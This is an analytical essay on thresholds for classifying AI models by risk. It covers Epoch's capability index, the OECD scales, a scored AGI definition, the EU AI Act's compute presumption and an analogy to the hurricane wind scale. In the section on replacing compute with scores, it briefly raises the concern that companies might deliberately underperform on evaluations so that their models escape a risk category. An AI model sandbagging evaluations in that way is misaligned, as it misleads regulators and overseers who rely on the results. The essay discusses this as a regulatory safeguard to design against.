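Newer models really are more capable, so release date is more than a nuisance variable to remove. But if the fall is real, a single index works better for comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 model than for comparing two models from the same month. A company deciding whether its new model is unusually dangerous often has to make the second kind of comparison.

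### What an index does well

Epoch AI estimates that a single benchmark usually saturates in one to three years. An index can drop saturated benchmarks or add harder ones and continue the same series, whereas OpenAI had to replace its cybersecurity tests within months.

It also works when some results are missing. Epoch needs at least four scores for a model that lie between 10% and 90% after rescaling, since scores near the ends reveal little. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a score to a measurement whose error bar depends on the model's position on the curve. With ARC-AGI's slope, scores from 47.5% to 52.5% span about 1 index point, while scores from 92.5% to 97.5% span more than 5.

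The estimates also changed very little when Ho and colleagues varied how many scores a model needed for inclusion. They explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This was encouraging evidence that the estimates capture more than performance on the tests used to produce them. Epoch has since added METR's horizons to the index, so the same check would now be partly circular.

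The index may be most useful for detecting a change of pace, which doesn't require knowing what a value of 150 means. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect within two to three months that the rate of progress had doubled. In April, Anthropic measured acceleration with its own version of the index, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*. Values from Anthropic's version aren't comparable with Epoch's, so a threshold written for one can't be applied to the other.

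### From an index value to a category

Suppose a company starts its highest category at 145 on Epoch's index. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves", so the company would have to explain what a model at 145 can do. Epoch can translate 145 into expected benchmark scores, such as 49% on WeirdML and 48% on ARC-AGI. But those scores don't show whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, and another model at 145 could score quite differently.

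The scale also doesn't show how a model compares with people, because Epoch AI measures difficulty by how other AI models perform. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human baselines, but notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. A single difficulty value can't describe such a benchmark for both groups, so the paper extends the index to four abilities.

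Measurement error also matters near the threshold. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a value of 147.06, with a 90% interval from 145.34 to 148.51, which puts it clearly in the category. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a value of 144.63 and an interval from 142.62 to 147.29, so its category is uncertain.

### When old scores move

A model can also change category long after its release without anyone retesting it. Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, so new results for one model can shift the values of others. Epoch describes these shifts as slight, but they can still move a model near a threshold into a different category.

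New benchmarks are a likely source of such shifts. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the data can't show how hard the test is, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty. The estimate changes once better models produce more informative scores. The set of tests also keeps changing. One July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven additions to the index.

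New data about either of the two fixed models can also change the index values of other models. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose that before the final rescaling, the fit gives Sonnet a capability of 1.8, GPT-5 2.6 and a new model 3.0 (invented figures). The new model is 1.5 times as far above Sonnet as GPT-5 is, so its index value is 130 + 1.5 × 20 = 160. If later data raise GPT-5's capability to 2.65 and leave the other two unchanged, GPT-5 stays at 150 and the new model drops to 158.2. The new model would then no longer qualify for a category that starts at 160.

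The Artificial Analysis index has moved much further because the firm replaces tests and changes weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 scored 53 in August (Willison, 2026) and 36 in September on version 4.3. Claude Fable 5 went from 60 in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026) to 50 on version 4.3. With a threshold of 45, DeepSeek's model would have left the category and Fable 5 would have stayed. Lowering the threshold to match the new version wouldn't fully solve this, because the two scores fell by different amounts, 17 points for DeepSeek's model and 10 for Fable 5.

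Defenders of indices can fairly reply that rankings are much more stable than values. Zhu describes a price index built from benchmark scores. When tests flagged for contamination were removed, the order of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. A buyer who wants the best model can ignore that shift, but it could change which models cross a regulator's fixed threshold.

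A company could classify models with a frozen version of the index, keeping the same tests, difficulties and slopes. Old models would keep their categories, but the frozen tests would eventually saturate and the index would lose its main advantage over a single benchmark. It might be better to freeze each version for a set period, then reclassify every model under the next one and publish the old and new results together.

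### Dangerous specialists

A capability index doesn't help identify a model that is dangerous in one area and ordinary elsewhere. Epoch warns that highly specialized models may score low despite being very capable in their domain. A model that excels at designing pathogens could stay below any reasonable threshold on general capability.

The gap is large for hacking. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* states that the general index "contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks", so Epoch added 34 of them to build a separate Cyber ECI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* used an earlier set of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. The early version of that model has a Cyber ECI but no general ECI, so a threshold on the general index couldn't have classified it.

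Separate indices for each danger are an improvement, but Epoch's aren't yet suitable for fixed thresholds. Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index and warns against using them to compare long-term progress between domains. If hacking ability improved twice as fast as everything else for several years, the Cyber ECI would not show it, and a threshold set today would let through models that were increasingly capable at hacking.

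## The OECD scales and a scored definition of AGI: separate levels or a sum

Epoch's index compares AI models with one another. Two other projects compare AI with people, but they differ in how they treat a system that is strong in one ability and weak in another. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rates AI in nine domains and keeps the ratings separate, much as ADeLe does with its 18 scales. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores ten abilities and adds the results into one percentage. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult.

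### Nine domains, five levels

The OECD released its AI Capability Indicators on June 3, 2025. They are a beta version, because the OECD thinks experts will need more time to agree on them. Each domain has five levels described in words, from abilities that AI has had for a long time (level 1) to everything people can do in that domain (level 5).

A group of experts judged which level the best systems had reached by November 2024. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives their ratings and reasons.

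| Domain | Level | Example of a leading system | What AI still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | GPT-4o | Sound analytical reasoning |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's AIBO robot | Good perception of social cues |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning software | Reliability on problems put in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | Intentions and judgement of its own work |
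| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Evaluating its own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | Learning step by step from experience |
| Vision | 3 | Specialized vision systems | Coping with large changes in lighting |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | Working in clutter |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots | Reliable multi-step work |

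No domain is above level 3, partly because the experts wrote the scales with the steps AI had already taken at the lower levels and the remaining steps at the upper levels. A 3 in language therefore doesn't mean that AI is three-fifths of the way to human ability.

Level 3 may also be easier to reach in one domain than in another. Language models sometimes hallucinate, or present invented information as fact. AI overcomes this only at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but it can already evaluate knowledge critically at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD acknowledges that later versions may have to align the scales.

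Each of the nine ratings is for the best system in its domain, so together they don't describe any single system. The rating of 3 for creativity comes from AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, while language models typically reach level 2. A company classifying its own model would have to produce its own rating in every domain.

The newest language model used for the ratings was a preview of OpenAI's o1, so the table probably understates what AI can do now. The OECD promised that its next edition would review agents released in 2025. It has also published a 2026 paper on occupations and a technical report, which includes a draft tenth scale, for consciousness, that the OECD left out of the beta version.

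### How language models reached level 3

To reach a level on an OECD scale, a system must "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of that level's description. The language scale shows how loosely experts can apply this majority rule.

The scale has six dimensions: meaning, modality (such as text or speech), number of languages, knowledge, reasoning and learning. At level 3, AI reliably produces correct meanings, handles most modalities and a variety of languages, and draws on several bodies of text. It shows some forms of logic and social reasoning, and its developers can improve it with further training.

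The experts thought language models were excellent on knowledge, languages and this kind of learning, but poor at analytical reasoning, prone to hallucination and unable to learn dynamically. They placed the models on the border between levels 2 and 3, then chose 3 because the models had most of its other aspects. A rule requiring every aspect would probably have kept them at level 2.

Continuous learning, one of the three weaknesses, shouldn't have counted against level 3, because the scale doesn't mention it until level 4. The overview also doesn't include a tally of the dimensions, so an outsider can't tell whether "most" meant four or five of the six.

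The experts were stricter about problem solving. Language models could work on problems described in everyday language, which is a level 3 ability, but the OECD rated them closer to level 1 for the kinds of problems they could handle. The experts thought hallucination made them too brittle for level 3, though the same weakness hadn't kept them out of level 3 in language. A false statement may do more damage to a solution than to a conversation, but that is the experts' judgement and not part of the rule.

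A policymaker who reads only the summary table will miss this. The table briefly describes level 3 AI as having "advanced logical and social reasoning ability", but the full scale requires only some forms of both. The experts were most worried about reasoning.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities, each worth 10 points, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed that theory from about a century of research into how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

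| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, on which GPT-4 scored zero. The two models scored the same on speed and on both kinds of long-term memory.

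Because the definition is a list of tasks and not a fixed benchmark, graders can use the best tests available at the time. This makes saturation less of a problem, but two graders could give the same model different totals, and someone has to grade every new model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project site still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A November paper, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), still took its figures for a frontier model from the 2025 scores.

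A total of 100% signifies AGI. Each ability contributes at most 10 points, so a system needs full marks on every ability to reach 100%, and superhuman mathematics can't make up for a poor memory. At that threshold, the sum is equivalent to an all-must-pass rule. The weights matter only below 100%, where every score so far falls and where a regulator would probably want to set a threshold.

### The case for equal weights

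Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and cover the major areas of cognition. They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

Equal weights have an advantage over weights fitted to data, as in Epoch's index. A test on which every model scores zero adds almost no information to a fitted index. With equal weights, long-term memory storage still counts for a tenth of the total, so the gap remains visible.

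But the weights are equal only at the top level. Within long-term memory retrieval, avoiding hallucinations is worth 4 points and producing ideas fluently is worth 6. A model that stopped hallucinating completely would gain as many points as GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 by transcribing speech. Most people who use these models at work would surely value the first improvement more.

An ability that isn't on the list has a weight of zero. Psychologists' lists of broad human abilities include physical and sensory ones such as touch, smell and coordination. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, the AGI score leaves out six of them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that draws on the same theory but gives physical skill half the weight and splits the rest among four mental abilities. A system with full marks on those four and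 no physical skill would score 50%, or 80% if all five had equal weight.

The theory fixes only the list of abilities. People still choose how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the abilities and how to combine the results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this criticism of scores based on human psychology in general.

### Two systems with 70%

Suppose one system scores 100% on seven abilities and zero on the other three, while a second scores 70% on all ten. Both have a total score of 70%. A third system that scores 60% on all ten ranks below the first, even though it has no severe weakness.

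The table compares three ways of combining the scores. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The minimum is the lowest score.

| System | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven abilities at 100%, three at 0% (invented) | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Seven abilities at 100%, three at 10% (invented) | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| All ten at 70% (invented) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
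| All ten at 60% (invented) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 0% |

Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar warning that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting the profile as well as the total. They also compare the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which is a better argument for taking the minimum score than for adding the scores.

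### What a zero should cost

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths hide severe weaknesses. He proposes a family of means that includes all three columns of the table:

*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) ÷ *n*)^(1 ÷ *p*)

Here the *s* values are the *n* scores, and *p* controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* falls without limit. Fourati averages the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

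His geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16% rather than 0%, mainly because he replaced each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the mean from being zero. He also used a slightly earlier set of scores, with a total of 58%. The result depends heavily on the replacement value. With the scores in the table above, raising GPT-5's memory storage from zero to 0.0001% gives a geometric mean of 15%, and raising it to 1% gives 39%, although no memory test could distinguish those two values. This problem also partly affects his 24%, which includes the geometric mean and stricter means.

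Fourati also argues that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, since GPT-5 scored much higher on many other benchmarks.

A zero in one ability may not cripple a system. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage but still completed roughly half of METR's software tasks that take a person about two hours, so a geometric mean of zero would describe it poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how models make up for poor long-term memory by keeping large amounts of text in their context windows, and for unreliable recall by searching the web. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think, perhaps rightly, that they fail on work that requires weeks of accumulated context.

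Keeping the sum and adding a minimum for each ability would be a simpler way for a regulator to prevent strengths from hiding a serious gap. Suppose a category requires a total of at least 50% and at least 30% on every ability. GPT-5 has a high enough total but misses the category only because of its memory storage score. The system with three zeros also misses it, while both of the even systems qualify. Unlike a geometric mean, this rule shows which ability kept a system out.

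But a minimum can't show gaps that earlier averaging has hidden. GPT-5 scores 60% for auditory processing, with full marks for speech recognition, two-thirds of the marks for its voice, and zeros for distinguishing speech sounds, keeping rhythm and judging music. To reflect those zeros, the minimum would have to apply to the narrower abilities too, and each one added would make the rule stricter.

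### From most tasks to all ten faculties

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used the word "most" in its scale before the OECD did. It defined levels by comparison with percentiles of human performance and required a system to reach a level on most cognitive tasks. Depending on what "most" means, the invented system with seven perfect scores and three zeros might qualify for the top level.

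The framework also separated narrow systems from general ones. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that this treats generality as all or nothing, and they propose five degrees instead.

Google DeepMind has since dropped the word "most". In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition. They would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of people each system outperforms on each faculty, without combining the results into a total. A system below the human median on even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses", while one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real situations.

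This rule is much stricter than it looks, because most people would fail it. If the ten faculties were independent, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which raises the figure. But even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 (a value chosen for illustration) and scores followed a bell curve, only about 9% of people would pass. A system could therefore be more capable than a typical person and still fall short. Most people would also fall short of a full AGI score. Few well-educated adults would get full marks on everything, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas.

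No one can fully apply the new rule yet, either. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier efforts, including the AGI score, for incomplete coverage and weak comparisons with people, but they also say that existing tests can't reliably measure all ten faculties. In March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing. Burnell and colleagues also admit that researchers still have to show how much each faculty matters for real work. Without that evidence, it is hard to justify requiring any one faculty for a category.

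### What a policymaker can do with each

The sum is better for following progress. A rise from 27% to 57% in about two years is clearly fast, while an OECD level is so broad that AI could improve for years without reaching the next one. But a minister who knows only that a system scored 57% can't tell whether it is mediocre at everything or excellent at some things and very poor at others.

The separate levels are more useful for questions about a particular kind of work. The OECD (2026) compared its indicators with the demands of different occupations and found that some occupations are most exposed to AI that handles language and reasoning, and others to robotics and machine vision. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative jobs are the closest match with current AI. With a single total, progress in language would make AI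 look closer to replacing warehouse workers too.

Still, a level hides differences within a domain. GPT-4o and Sony's AIBO are both at level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o has a strong social memory but no body, while AIBO has a body but is worse at solving social problems. A care home that needed one of these abilities would learn very little from knowing that both systems are at level 2.

Neither scale is a good trigger for safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic or attack critical infrastructure. A regulator that waited for a total of 80%, or for level 4 in most domains, could miss a system that was already dangerous. Irregular's method of setting minimum levels for each threat would be safer, but the domains in these two scales are probably too broad for it.

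## The EU's systemic-risk category: a compute threshold and a list of criteria

The European Union's AI Act has a category, *systemic risk*, that triggers safeguards by law. It applies only to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The provider of a model in this category (usually the company that developed it) must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. As with Anthropic's research threshold, judgement can settle whether a model is in the category, but here a regulator makes that judgement.

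The main indicator is not a benchmark. It is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model.

### Two ways into the category

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the law as it stood on July 27, 2026. A model belongs in the category if it meets either of two conditions, which makes this an any-one rule:

- It has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable methods that include indicators and benchmarks.
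- The Commission, the EU's executive body, decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, having regard to a list of criteria in Annex XIII.

The Act presumes that a model meets the first condition if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider can contest the presumption.

High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that this level is not fixed, so it rises as the best models improve. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

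Article 51 does not name a benchmark or a passing score. The Commission can add them through delegated acts, which are rules that fill in or update parts of the law. Until it does, according to the guidelines, a benchmark score cannot trigger a provider's duty to notify the Commission.

### Seven criteria and no weights

In the version that legislators adopted in 2024, Annex XIII lists these criteria:

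1. the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the model
2. the quality or size of the training data
3. training compute, or a substitute such as the cost, time or energy that training took
4. the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
5. results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is, how well it adapts to new tasks and which tools it can use
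6. reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users there
7. the number of registered end users

The annex does not weight the criteria or give a rule for resolving conflicts between them. The only numerical threshold in the list is 10,000 users, and reaching it meets only the sixth criterion. *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, calls for an "overall assessment".

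A simple majority count would work badly because the criteria overlap. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so the first three criteria largely measure the same thing. The last two both measure how widely people use the model. A large, popular model with poor benchmark results could meet five of the seven criteria, while a small model with excellent results but few users might meet only the fifth.

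An outside study for the Commission goes further, proposing that large-scale use alone can make even a model that isn't advanced potentially harmful to society, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. A model could then enter the category because of its reach, even if its capabilities were weak.

Leaving the criteria unweighted lets the Commission deal with a model nobody foresaw. But a company can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model, and two officials with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions.

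### An expensive model with weak scores

The figures in this table are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Best current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.4 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| Knowledge test | 48% | 86% | 88% |
| Coding test | 35% | 81% | 79% |
| Mathematics test | 30% | 62% | 75% |

Model A is above the compute threshold, and its developer knows this early because it has to reserve the computers in advance. Under *Article 52*, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Under the guidelines, it should estimate the compute before the main training run begins.

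At that point, Model A has no scores. To argue that the model won't have high-impact capabilities, the company can submit forecasts, for example by extrapolating from smaller models. The burden of proof is on the company, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the compute line, in this case by a factor of 2.4. The company can't avoid the category by pointing to its safeguards, since the Commission regards these as a way of managing the risk and not as evidence that there is none.

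The extra duties still apply while the Commission considers the company's arguments. If it rejects them, Model A stays in the category and counts as having been there since it crossed the threshold. If it accepts them, Model A leaves the category on the day the company hears the decision. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, perhaps because further training has made the model much better. The Commission could also designate Model A later under Annex XIII, for example if it became extremely popular.

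The company behind Model A would have a good case if its forecasts were close to the scores in the table. But a company that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to forecast low scores, and under Article 52, it presents its arguments with the notification, which may be months before anyone can test the model.

### A cheap model with strong scores

Model B is below the compute threshold, so the presumption doesn't apply and its developer doesn't have to notify anyone. It may still meet the first condition in Article 51, which depends on capability. It beats the best current model at coding, almost equals it on knowledge and is 13 points behind in mathematics. Whether that "matches" the most advanced models depends on how the tests are combined, which the Act doesn't specify. Model B qualifies under an any-one rule but not under an all-must-pass rule.

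In practice, Model B probably stays out of the category until the Commission designates it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 experts according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The duties under an Annex XIII designation start when the Commission informs the company. After six months, the company may ask for a reassessment if it gives new and detailed reasons.

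Model B could also enter the category through more training. The guidelines treat a model as the same model after its own developer modifies it, and Recital 111 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. Another 4.5 × 10^24 operations would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply even if the model's scores hadn't changed.

The procedure makes it easier to correct a wrongful inclusion than a wrongful omission. If the compute threshold wrongly puts Model A in the category, its developer has the information and the motive to object, but if the threshold wrongly leaves Model B out, the Commission has to identify the model without being notified.

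### The first months of enforcement

The obligations began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

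In late August 2026, the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, and it was reviewing the answers in October. Arab 48 notes that such a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, and it doesn't mention a designation under Annex XIII or a dispute over the compute presumption. A few days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the first test of enforcement, which is separate from classification.

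Outsiders may not learn much about disputes over which models belong in the category. The Commission must publish a list of the models in it, while protecting trade secrets, but Article 52 doesn't require it to publish the arguments of companies that want their models kept off the list.

The Commission designated ChatGPT in 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act. That law covers large online services, and its threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. The designation applies to the service and doesn't classify the models behind it under the AI Act.

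### The case for compute

Compute is easy to estimate. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. If Model A has 200 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, the result is

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

The company knows both numbers before training starts, but it learns the benchmark scores only once the model exists and could be stolen. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, similarly defends compute, arguing that it tends to rise with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it.

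Compute also avoids most of the faults that make benchmarks disagree. Leaked answers, broken tasks and a poor harness don't change the number of operations used in training. It would also be considerably harder for a company to hide a large training run from an inspector with access to its records than to make a model do badly on a test on purpose.

### The case against it

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Its guidelines use a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. One of their counterexamples is a model trained with 10^24 operations that isn't general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech.

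A compute threshold can miss capable models too. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) identifies more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine the threshold. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's outputs and can gain some of its ability with much less compute. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards, which can add a lot of skill for relatively little compute.

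Training compute also doesn't account for how much a model reasons when it answers. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 more than tripled with higher reasoning effort, although its training was the same.

A fixed threshold also fits badly with a definition that changes over time. As companies spend more on training, more models will pass 10^25 without being among the best. In the invented table, the best model used 20 times that amount. Better methods will also let some very capable models stay below the threshold. Raising the threshold would reduce the first error but increase the second, so no single threshold can fix both.

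The Act allows for this by letting the Commission change the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend regular reviews and propose that companies notify the Commission when they commit the resources for the main training run. Compute seems well suited as an early signal of which models deserve a closer look, but it is a much less convincing basis for a final judgment of what a model can do.

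### Replacing compute with scores

The European Commission (2025) released that study in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a set of six from the Joint Research Centre, its science service. The studies are outside advice, not Commission policy. One of them, by Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities directly.

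Their method takes a weighted average of scores on a varied set of general benchmarks. It finds the weights with principal components analysis, the technique Zhu applied to the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The regulator selects a reference model to set the threshold, and a model whose combined score reaches it has high-impact capabilities.

Suppose the statistical analysis gives weights of 40% to knowledge, 40% to coding and 20% to mathematics. Model A then scores 39.2, Model B 79.2 and the best current model 81.8. If the best model is the reference, Model B falls short. If the regulator picks a slightly older reference model with a score of 75, Model B is in the category. The result here therefore depends on the reference model, and Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one depends on legal, policy and risk considerations.

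They recommend updating the method every six months and having experts from several fields oversee the choice of benchmarks. That is sensible, since two of their suggested tests, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, are old by the standards of the field. They also want measures to stop companies from deliberately underperforming on the tests, because this rule might give companies a legal reason to prefer low scores, even though high scores help their marketing.

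*A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* does something similar for the wider general-purpose category. It uses ADeLe to rate a model in four cognitive domains, then combines the ratings into one measure of generality. The Commission has said it may consider benchmarks for that category in the future, but for now it relies on compute and the kinds of output a model can produce.

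### A year behind the best

Another way to keep up with progress is to measure how far a model is behind the leaders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the developers of "frontier" AI, which it defines as general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". It recommends a basic audit for frontier AI in general and a more thorough one for the companies closest to the state of the art.

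A one-year window is looser than the EU definition. It includes a model that is one point behind the best on every benchmark, which the EU wording, read literally, excludes. The window also doesn't require a compute estimate, so it could cover Model B as soon as somebody tests it.

Applying the definition still requires a broad set of benchmarks and a rule for combining them. Suppose the record score passed Model B's 62% in mathematics 14 months ago and its 86% in knowledge one month ago. Model B leads in coding, so its lag there is zero. Its average lag is 5 months, which makes it a frontier model. If it had to be within a year of the record on every test, it would not qualify because of its 14-month lag in mathematics.

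At least months give the different tests a common unit, which percentages don't. On a saturated benchmark, though, the delay has no clear meaning.

Under any relative definition, an older model can also drop out of the category because its competitors have improved, even though it can still do everything it could before. That is reasonable if the aim is to audit the leading companies, but harder to defend if the category exists because a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, unless defenses have improved in the meantime.

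The EU's procedure partly avoids this by making it hard for a model to leave the category. A provider whose model the Commission designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months. Article 52 does not describe a reassessment for a model that entered through the compute presumption, even if it falls far behind newer models.

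## Hurricane categories: choosing one indicator out of three

The EU's list of seven criteria has no rule for a model that meets some of them and not others. The American hurricane scale had a similar gap for nearly 40 years. It gave ranges for three indicators in each category, and in 2010 the US National Hurricane Center dealt with disagreements between the indicators by keeping only one.

### Three columns and no clear rule

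Herbert Saffir, a consulting engineer, and Robert Simpson, then the Center's director, created the Saffir-Simpson scale in 1971, according to Soundings' *The new hurricane scale doesn't take storm surge into account but includes damage estimates*. Each of the scale's five categories had ranges for a storm's highest sustained wind, central air pressure, and storm surge (the seawater it pushes onto land). These are the ranges as NOAA, the agency that runs the Center, lists them.

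| Category | Wind (meters per second) | Central pressure (millibars) | Storm surge (meters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33–42 | Above 980 | 1.0–1.7 |
| 2 | 43–49 | 965–979 | 1.8–2.6 |
| 3 | 50–58 | 945–964 | 2.7–3.8 |
| 4 | 59–69 | 920–944 | 3.9–5.6 |
| 5 | Above 69 | Below 920 | Above 5.6 |

Forecasters used pressure as a substitute for wind in the 1970s and 1980s because they did not routinely have accurate wind measurements from aircraft until 1990, according to the National Hurricane Center's *The Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* (2021). The scale also included expected surge, so people on the coast could look up how much water a storm of a given strength would bring.

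This works well only if a storm's wind, pressure and surge usually fall in the same row. The version in the Plymouth State Weather Center's *Tropical Storm Criteria* joins the three ranges with "and/or". Under "or", a storm needs only one measure within a category's range to qualify, while under "and" it needs all three.

### Ike, Charley and Katrina

The Center justified the change by citing Ike and Charley, two hurricanes whose surges were far outside the range for their winds. The National Park Service's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Scale* makes a similar point with Hurricane Katrina. Katrina's surge height in the table below comes from Bloemendaal (2021), *Adequately reflecting the severity of tropical cyclones using the new Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale*, which proposes a replacement for the scale.

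| Hurricane | Category by wind | Peak surge | Category by surge on the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ike, Texas, 2008 | 2 | About 6.1 m | 5 |
| Charley, Florida, 2004 | 4 | About 2.1 m | 2 |
| Katrina, Louisiana, 2005 | 3 | 8.6 m | 5 |

Charley was two categories above Ike by wind but three below by surge. An any-one rule for wind and surge would put Ike in Category 5 and Charley in Category 4, while an all-must-pass rule would put both in Category 2.

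Much of the difference was size. Ike's hurricane-force winds reached up to 125 miles from its center, while Charley's reached 25 miles at most. Surge also depends on the water depth near the shore, the shape of the land, the storm's speed and the angle at which it hits the coast. The same hurricane could therefore produce very different surges in two places, so no single range of surge heights could be right for a wind category everywhere.

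In February 2010, NOAA (2010) announced a revised scale that uses only wind. Claims Journal (2010) reports that the revision took more than a year and that five wind engineers supplied new descriptions of the damage. It also says an earlier update had removed pressure, but the Center's account includes pressure in what this revision removed.

### What the wind scale gained

The National Hurricane Center wanted to reduce public confusion and make the scale easier to defend scientifically. Wind alone now determines the category, so forecasters no longer have to decide how to categorize a storm like Ike. The categories also have a fairly clear meaning. The Center estimates that damage rises about fourfold with each category, so a Category 4 hurricane does roughly 64 times as much damage as a Category 1.

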